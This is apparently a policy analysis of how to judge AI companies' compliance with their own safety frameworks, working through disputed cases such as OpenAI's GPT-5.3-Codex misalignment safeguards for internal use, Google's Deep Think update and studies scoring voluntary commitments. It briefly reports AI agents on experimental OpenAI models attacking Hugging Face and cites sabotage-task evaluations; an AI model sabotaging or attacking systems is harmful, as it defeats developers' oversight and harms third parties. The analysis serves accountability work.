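A record should explain its reasoning clearly enough for a hostile reader to repeat it. If it says only that experts found a breach, readers can't tell whether the experts read the policy correctly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is so young that companies rarely make claims an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody can develop safety standards from expert evaluators' opaque judgment. METR could not publish much of its evidence on Anthropic, but it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not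 discuss.

The company's reply belongs in the record even when it is unconvincing. Fortune (2026) printed OpenAI's answer to an earlier Midas Project allegation about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the group had misread its framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". That concession helps readers judge the case, and they would have missed it if Fortune had reported only the accusation.

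Published corrections are a good sign, because everyone who does this work makes mistakes. For example, when METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published the original and updated reviews together and listed the differences.

Authors should disclose their funding, jobs and rivalries. *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Rivalry can also affect which evidence becomes public. Many internal OpenAI documents came out in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who controls its competitor xAI. The documents can be genuine and still give a one-sided picture, because Musk's lawyers had reason to look for the most damaging ones.

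A record that compares companies should apply the same tests to all of them. A group may reasonably study just one company, but it cannot then show that the company is worse than others.

Some of these tests matter more than others. An openly hostile group that links to the documents and quotes them accurately is more useful than a neutral one that asks readers to trust it without showing the documents.

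### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, is a good case for these tests. It grades OpenAI on its first year under an agreement with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. OpenAI restructured its business under that agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. The table separates the facts a reader can check from the judgments based on them.

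| Subject | Checkable fact | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 2 of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the for-profit's board | OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent" |
| Business deals | OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and two other OpenAI directors or executives held shares | The deal is part of a "pattern of self-dealing" |
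| Mission | OpenAI's mission statement no longer mentions safety | OpenAI has moved away from safety |
| Safety teams | OpenAI closed four teams in about two years | OpenAI "has dismantled safety teams since" the restructuring |
| Safety committee | The agreement requires the Foundation to staff and fund it properly | OpenAI's record suggests that the Foundation might not have done so |

OpenAI kept its promise about the board. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add one director who did not also sit on the for-profit's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. That was nearly seven weeks before the deadline, though the writers call it "the last minute". They may well be right that two such directors out of eleven are too few for real independence, but that is a criticism of the agreement, not evidence that OpenAI breached it.

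The claim about safety teams has a worse problem. Its four teams include Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which OpenAI closed in 2024, before the agreement existed, so at most two of the closures can have come "since". Its link also goes to a careers blog rather than to an OpenAI document or the original reporting. The Cerebras claim has better support, since it cites material from Musk's lawsuit, but shareholdings prove only a conflict of interest. Showing self-dealing would also require evidence of how OpenAI handled the conflict, such as whether the shareholders took part in the decision.

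The fair verdict on the safety committee is "unknowable". Not For Private Gain (2026), a separate coalition that also monitors the agreement, similarly worries that the Foundation may lack the staff and access it needs, but adds that much of the relevant information is not public. The agreements require OpenAI's for-profit to produce an annual report on its mission, which should be one source of information. The first report was due soon after the coalition wrote in September.

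Members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, probably wrote the Report Card. The Report Card refers to a letter that "we" sent Bonta in May 2026 about the board's independence, and a press release from the Economic Security Project describes a letter in which EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to examine the same issue. This attribution is an inference. Not For Private Gain is an unlikely author, because the Report Card cites it as an outside watchdog.

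The Report Card is good at providing links and dates, but it presents the company's side poorly. Its section on the board contains no reply from OpenAI. Its tone is also hostile throughout, though critics can be firm without being hostile. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but credited the attorneys general of California and Delaware with winning 20 concessions and substantially improving on OpenAI's first proposal. The Report Card is best used as a list of leads, with each claim traced to its source before anyone repeats it.

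### Visibility bias

Even a credible record can mislead, because it contains only the breaches that somebody could see. Critics can find more breaches at companies that disclose more, so those companies can look worse than secretive ones that behave the same way.

In a hypothetical case, two companies each make ten promises and break two. Outsiders can see 80 percent of breaches at the more open company and 10 percent at the more secretive one. On average, they would find 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 breaches at the open company and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 at the secretive one. The open company would appear to have broken eight times as many promises, although both broke the same number.

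If each breach is equally likely to come to light, independently of the other, the secretive company has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of having a clean record, compared with 4 percent for the open company. Even if the secretive company broke all ten promises, only one breach would come to light on average, fewer than the open company's average of 1.6.

Counting the promises that outsiders can check works better than dividing the number of known breaches by the visibility rate. Nobody knows the real rate, and dividing by it would still give a zero to a company with no known breaches. Suppose the visibility rates differ because outsiders can check eight of the open company's promises and only one of the secretive company's. The expected breaches are then 1.6 out of 8 checkable promises for the open company and 0.2 out of 1 for the secretive company, or 20 percent for both.

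This fix has limits. With one checkable promise, the secretive company's observed rate can only be 0 or 100 percent, so it is very weak evidence of the company's overall record. A company may also hide the very areas where it breaks its promises, which would make even the corrected rate too favorable. Some ratings instead favor open companies by giving credit for disclosure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic earned the highest overall grade partly for its relatively strong transparency. A simpler option is for a compliance record to list the promises nobody could check next to the breaches it found. The secretive company's entry would then be "no breaches found; nine of ten promises uncheckable", which is much more accurate than "no breaches found" alone.

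## Judging cases where the company disputes the breach

Even when the promise and the conduct are both public, a company can deny that it broke the promise. The Midas Project raised three such cases in 2026, two about OpenAI and one about Google. The OpenAI cases are mainly about what the company had promised, while the Google case is also about which model it had released.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

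OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. The rules in force were in the April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A table lists the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply in separate columns.

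A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks. For that level, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model in a "large-scale internal deployment", and cites an appendix with examples. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could be especially dangerous inside OpenAI if it is good at hacking, because it might break through the company's own controls.

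The dispute is about a phrase in the risk column, where OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise its ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column does not mention long-range autonomy.

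GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company gave the rating as a precaution. It was not certain the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored what users did with it, and required identity checks for people who often used its riskier hacking abilities.

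These measures protect against malicious users. When OpenAI's own staff used the model, an automated system reviewed the model's activity afterward. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and assesses whether its safeguards are good enough.

The Midas Project alleged that the High rating required the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI released the model without them, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

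OpenAI had already responded in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous, and could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any model rated High in cybersecurity and used internally, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this.

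### Testing both readings of the clause

OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm", and the only misalignment risk in that row of the table arises in combination with autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long, it probably can't carry out the sabotage that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

The ambiguity also predates the dispute. Ten months earlier, Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but he added in a footnote that the rule might also require long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". In the same post he called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so he had little reason to excuse it. His footnote is good evidence against the critics who said the wording was plain, including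 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026).

The Midas Project's reading still fits the text better. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", so it could easily have added autonomy there. It also wrote a separate rule that a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category needs a misalignment safeguards report. If the cybersecurity entry also depended on autonomy, it would add little to this rule. The argument is not conclusive, because OpenAI listed the separate rule only as a "potential response".

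The appendix that the disputed entry cites is stronger evidence. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement. Listing it there would be odd if it meant that the requirement never applied.

The readings therefore differ mainly in what OpenAI has to prove. The Midas Project reads a High rating as requiring OpenAI to show that the risk is under control, which it can do by showing that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI reads the requirement as applying only once it has concluded that the model can act autonomously.

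If the Midas Project is right about the text, OpenAI probably breached it. The appendix suggests proving a lack of autonomy with evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line.

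OpenAI could also have argued that its monitoring counted as a safeguard, since the appendix is only illustrative and its examples include monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards. Or it could have argued that the model was well aligned, since the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. OpenAI did not claim to have met the requirement in either way, and it had already called its monitoring inadequate.

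If OpenAI is right about the text, the dispute becomes one of fact, and the system card contains evidence on both sides.

| Tester | Finding | Bearing on long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | Suggests more autonomy; OpenAI itself saw "improved long-horizon autonomy" |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body | The model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis | Suggests more autonomy |
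| Irregular, a security company | The model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks | Suggests less autonomy |
| Apollo Research | The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex | Indirect, since the tasks were short and Apollo told the model to commit sabotage |

Apollo also warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's defense is such an argument.

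OpenAI's definitions also weaken its defense. One of the two ways a model can reach High in cybersecurity is by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". A model that can do this has most of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, which it illustrates with a cyberattack carried out without human direction. OpenAI treated the model as having the cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it.

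Mowshowitz argues that a company must assume its model has a dangerous level of autonomy if it cannot rule that out. The rule is sensible and fits OpenAI's statement in the framework that one-time tests give "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. But OpenAI never wrote the rule down for autonomy. Mowshowitz also goes too far in saying that OpenAI admitted it could not rule out High autonomy. OpenAI admitted that its tests were weak but maintained that it had no evidence of the capability.

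OpenAI broke its commitment under the Midas Project's reading, while under OpenAI's own reading, whether it did is unknowable. The public evidence does not show under either reading that OpenAI had met its commitment or was exempt from it. A fair compliance record would list the case as a probable breach that the company disputes, and include both readings.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) connected the two disputes. The attack shows that the clause dealt with a real danger, though it can't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of in February, because it involved other models.

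### Google's Deep Think update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader trigger for new evaluations. As Gallagher quotes it, Google commits to running them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The quoted wording does not require Google to publish them.

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model uses extra computation on hard problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test of abstract pattern puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, released three months earlier, had scored 31.1 percent. The new score is undisputed. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified it, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) takes it from ARC Prize's website. Google made the update available to subscribers on its AI Ultra plan and to selected outside researchers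 and companies, but published no safety results with it.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Google's answers changed, according to Gallagher:

1. Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google had published these as Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).
2. Google had also "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

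Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* adds that Google still did not think its framework required the extra tests, but that it promised to share the results soon.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and Mowshowitz states it as fact. If they are right, Google's first answer was wrong and cited evaluations of a different model.

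The scores support them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, 46 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The total gain was 53.5 points, so about 86 percent of it was available from the new model alone.

While people still believed that Deep Think used the old model, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google. He argued that a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computation it uses to answer. Anyone willing to spend enough could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, so in his view the release itself changed little. He said companies should instead measure what each model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computation.

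Brown's argument about testing is a good one, but it does little to justify doing no tests. Mowshowitz replied that if users could already get this performance from Gemini 3 Pro, Google should have tested for it when it released that model, and if they could not, Google needed to test Deep Think separately. Offering an expensive technique as a ready-made feature also makes it available to people who could not have built it themselves. Brown's argument is much weaker if Google changed the underlying model.

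Google's trigger was almost certainly met. A rise in score from 31.1 to 84.6 percent is a material increase in performance in any ordinary sense. The quoted trigger is not limited to dangerous capabilities, so it would apply even if, as Google could argue, abstract puzzles have little to do with weapons or hacking. The reason to test again is to find out whether dangerous capabilities have increased too. Google also announced a rating of 3455 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and programming skill is more relevant to hacking.

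Google says it ran the evaluations, and nothing public contradicts this claim. But it published no results at launch, so nobody outside the company could confirm that it had tested the model before release. The verdict on the duty to evaluate is therefore "unknowable", though Google may well have met that duty.

SB 53 separately requires a transparency report at release. If Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google published the model card seven days after subscribers began using the model, which would be late performance. In the card, Google only summarized the framework tests, reporting that the model had reached no alert thresholds beyond those Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google's later results indicated that Deep Think was no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once its higher cost was taken into account. The delay probably did no harm, but users could not have known that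 during the week.

Google's first answer could be more serious than the delay because it may have been a false statement under SB 53. If the spokesperson was misinformed, the law's good-faith exception could apply. Only internal messages could show who at Google knew which model was running, so whoever keeps a compliance record should include both answers without guessing at the motive.

### The missing risk tiers

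In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which according to Forlini is the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier has its own safeguards.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Version 2, April 2025 | May 2026 |
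| Purpose | OpenAI's general approach to severe risks | Applies parts of that approach to specific legal obligations |
| Risks rated | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Ratings | High and Critical | Tiers one to three |
| Public rating of GPT-6 Astra by September 14, 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | None |

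The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had released three models without the promised tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards contained no tiers and no sections matching the four risks, which anyone could check by searching the cards. OpenAI did not deny this.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements", but none of these statements explains why the tiers were missing.

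The reply hints at the defense that the Frontier Governance Framework only describes what OpenAI already does under the Preparedness Framework. This is hard to accept, because OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework as "a public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations", and one of those obligations is to follow the framework the company publishes. If OpenAI published the document to satisfy SB 53, it cannot treat the promises in it as only a description of its existing practices.

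Ratings under the Preparedness Framework can't fill the gap either. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, and the framework has no rating for loss of control. The closest equivalents are areas such as long-range autonomy, which OpenAI studies but doesn't assign High or Critical thresholds. Even in cybersecurity, readers would need a rule for converting "Critical" into a tier. OpenAI published other safety results for Astra. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that refuses to help with fraud can still be hard to control.

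A better defense would be that OpenAI promised to assign tiers, not to publish them. Forlini's description of the framework uses the word "assign", while the Midas Project says OpenAI committed to publishing its risk assessments. If OpenAI promised only to assign tiers, it may have assigned them privately, and the system cards are not proof that it didn't. This is plausible because the framework's headings use the term "systemic risk" from European law, and under the European code companies send most such documents to regulators.

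However, SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk overlaps with three of the four risks in OpenAI's framework, all except harmful manipulation. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness results are an adequate summary for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, since the law does not prescribe tiers. It cannot make that argument about loss of control, so that is the strongest part of the allegation.

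The missing tiers are therefore probably a breach for loss of control. For the other risks, whether they are a breach depends on exactly what OpenAI promised to publish. Anyone repeating the allegation should first check whether OpenAI has since added the tiers, starting with the changelog it keeps for the GPT-5.6 preview card. If it has, the record should say how many days late they were, because the original cards were still incomplete on the day of release.

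### How to read an ambiguous promise

When a contract's wording, context and purpose still leave two reasonable meanings, a long-standing rule lets courts choose the one that is worse for the party that wrote the contract. The reason for this rule applies even more strongly to safety frameworks, because a company writes its framework alone, can make it as clear as it likes, and gets public credit for appearing strict. The company should not also get the benefit of the doubt if it later prefers a looser reading.

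Reading ambiguity against the company is open to a serious objection when the state wants to impose a penalty. Courts often resolve doubts about penal laws in favor of the accused, because people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. That concern has some weight even though SB 53's fines are civil, but less than usual because the company wrote the rule itself. A sensible compromise is for a public record to read real ambiguity against the company and label the result "probable breach", while an attorney general seeking a fine should also have evidence that the company understood the rule the same way.

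The ambiguity has to be real. A company that has just broken a commitment can find almost any wording unclear, so it helps to check whether anyone noticed the ambiguity earlier. In OpenAI's case, Stein-Perlman had noted it in a footnote. Stein-Perlman, a careful reader with no stake in the later dispute, also thought the strict reading more likely.

Readers should also be wary of an interpretation under which a promise requires nothing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows, and concludes that it guarantees very little. One reason to agree is that OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, "including accepting any residual risks". A broad reading of that power would excuse any release, and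 no safeguard in the document could bind the company. It is more reasonable to read the power as covering only the risk that remains after OpenAI has applied the required safeguards.

### Whether a later clarification counts

A company's clarification of a commitment should apply only from the day the company publishes it. Otherwise, companies could wait to see which commitments they had broken and then reinterpret them to excuse the breaches.

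OpenAI published its note about GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it released the model, but the disputed rule applied to large-scale internal use, and internal use had begun before the release. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's developers as saying that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its own training and manage its deployment. OpenAI never defined "large-scale", so it could argue that this use was too small to count. If the use did count, the clarification came after the safeguards were due.

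OpenAI also put the note in the wrong place, near the end of a system card, and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. A note that exempts a group of models from a safeguard is effectively a material change to the framework. Under SB 53, such a change belongs in the framework itself, with a justification.

Older evidence of what the company meant deserves more weight. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework. If records from 2025 show that the group already thought the safeguards depended on autonomy, OpenAI's account of its intentions is probably honest. That would help OpenAI against a charge of deception, but it would not change what the published words led the public to expect.

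Google's second answer was a factual correction and should be treated differently. If a company first says that old evaluations cover a release and then discloses new ones, the new information may well be true, and penalizing the correction would encourage companies to stay silent. Those who maintain the record should accept the new information as evidence and keep the original answer next to it.

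### Who should decide

At present, the company is the first to judge a disputed breach. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say in "cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered", but this authority does not clearly extend to ambiguity about which safeguards a covered model needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its advice and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, but it is also part of OpenAI. As Gallagher points out, no independent body settles such disputes before a model is released.

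A watchdog group should not make the final decision either. The Midas Project chooses which cases to bring and has a public position to defend, so its job is closer to a prosecutor's than a judge's. It does that job well when it quotes the rule and links to the evidence.

It would help to separate questions about what a commitment means from questions about the model. A judge can decide what OpenAI's table means by reading it, without access to GPT-5.3-Codex, but is much less able to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. That requires independent verification by people who can run the model and examine OpenAI's records, such as the evaluators now working inside the company. Establishing which model Deep Think was using also requires independent verification, although one engineer with access to Google's logs could probably do it in minutes.

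California's Attorney General could take either kind of question to court under SB 53. The office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Even a successful case would come long after the release. Companies could settle many of these questions sooner by publishing their interpretation before they rely on it. If OpenAI had published its note a month before staff began using GPT-5.3-Codex widely, critics could have objected in time for the company to add the safeguards.

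## Comparing companies by score

A compliance record for one company is a list of verdicts such as "broken", "late" and "unknowable". To compare companies, researchers turn these verdicts into scores. They choose a list of items to check, decide what counts as evidence, mark each company on each item and combine the marks. Any of these choices can change which company scores higher. The list matters most, because it determines whether the score measures how well companies keep their promises or how safely they behave. A company that promised very little can easily get a perfect score for keeping its promises.

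### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies to measure whether they had kept their promises. The companies were the seven that made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight that signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

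The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House text. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then wrote criteria for each indicator. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

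A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it met the criteria. The researchers searched these publications by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores through what they publish. The drawback is that a company can't lose a point for a failure that a journalist uncovers. Companies also kept their points when they did something that worked against the promise. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

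Two researchers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is generous. The team awarded points about half the time, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on about half the marks. The two researchers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. They also published every mark with a reason and its sources, so anyone who disagrees with a mark can change it and recalculate the score.

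### What the study found

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent), though it had had less than six months to act on its promises. The results are the best source for the average, because the abstract of the full paper gives 52 percent and the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54 percent. The published marks add up to 256 out of 480, which confirms 53.3 percent.

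| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Helping outsiders report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% | 8 |
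| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The researchers accept that a company that fully described its defenses would help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so other companies could probably disclose more without much danger. The low scores for helping outsiders report vulnerabilities are harder to excuse. Two of the main ways to help are offering rewards for finding flaws and adding AI systems to existing reward programs, and neither works unless outsiders know about it.

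The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Forum membership could itself earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69 percent to 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the July group's businesses better. If so, some of the high scorers may already have been doing what they promised, and the scores can't show how much the promises changed their behavior.

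The researchers made three recommendations to governments that negotiate such commitments:

- State the specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Write different commitments for companies that do different things, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that builds no models.
- Require public reporting, for example a report six months after signing that explains what the company did and whether it would have done so anyway.

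The last recommendation would help most with scoring. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments with the actions it has taken. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments, but it gives anyone checking a place to start.

### Missing evidence and promises that don't apply

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero if they found only weak evidence, or no evidence, that it had kept a promise. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For the other seven, a zero means that the company had not shown it kept the promise, though it may well have done so. OpenAI's score of 83 percent therefore means that it published adequate evidence on 83 percent of the indicators, not that it kept 83 percent of its promises.

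The rule could be strict. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered the risks named in the commitment.

Adobe's score depends heavily on how missing evidence is counted. Adobe scored 11 out of 30, but for ten of its 19 zeros, the researchers recorded only that they had found no relevant evidence. If those ten count as unknown, its score could be anywhere from 11 to 21, or 37 to 70 percent. The same calculation gives Anthropic a range of 80 to 87 percent. Anthropic would still be ahead, but the gap could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percentage points. Publishing a range is more honest than publishing a single figure, and it takes little extra work once a researcher has recorded the reason for each zero.

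When a promise did not apply to a company, the study did the opposite and awarded the points automatically. Anthropic got all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it makes no models that produce them. Half the companies got full points this way, which is one reason the average for that commitment is so high. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

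These automatic points distort the comparison more than the zeros do. Palantir scored 14 out of 30, but seven of those points were for indicators on audio, images and model weights, which the researchers thought did not apply to it. Without those indicators, it would have scored 7 out of 23, or 30 percent instead of 47. Apple does make image and audio models, and it earned none of the four points for marking their output. If it had never built such models, it would have received those four points automatically and doubled its score from 4 to 8.

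Palantir's automatic points also seem to have caused an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives the average for the security of model weights as 17 percent, while the results give 22.9 percent. The first figure counts Palantir as zero and the second as 100 percent. Leaving inapplicable indicators out of both the points and the total would have avoided the problem.

Weighting matters less here, but it can still change the order of companies with similar scores. Google scores 77 percent and Microsoft 73 percent if every indicator counts equally. If every commitment counts equally, Microsoft leads by 74 percent to 72, because public reporting, which has seven indicators, no longer counts for more than the security of model weights, which has three.

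### Grading the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to score in one respect, because they set a deadline of February 10, 2025, for publishing a safety framework. Nine days after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the original sixteen signatories. It found that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

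The count of ten measures whether companies kept their promises, while the letter grades also reflect the quality of what each company wrote and, where there was evidence, what it had done. By implication, the other six companies had fulfilled every part of the commitment, but none of the sixteen earned more than a B-. The Midas Project found that even the better frameworks, such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's, had vague thresholds that did not cover every serious risk.

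Judging the frameworks on quality as well as timing was reasonable, because some contained large exceptions. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A simple count of which companies had published a framework would have given both full marks. But that count is better for identifying who broke the Seoul promise, because a C for a weak framework does not show that a company broke it.

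The set of companies has changed since then. The UK government added signatories to its page on the AI Seoul Summit three days before the deadline, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined after the original sixteen. METR found that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Citations of the tracker's result should therefore include its date and the number of companies it covered.

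In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of those twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company could have scored 51 percent by combining the best practices that it and its competitors had already promised.

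Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised but did not check whether they kept those promises, so a company could get a high score and then ignore its framework. They also found that many of the promises were too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. It then gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li.

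Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards instead of grading companies against each other. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each area, then averaged the six area scores. The four indicators on existential safety together therefore count as much toward the overall score as the ten on information sharing.

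| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
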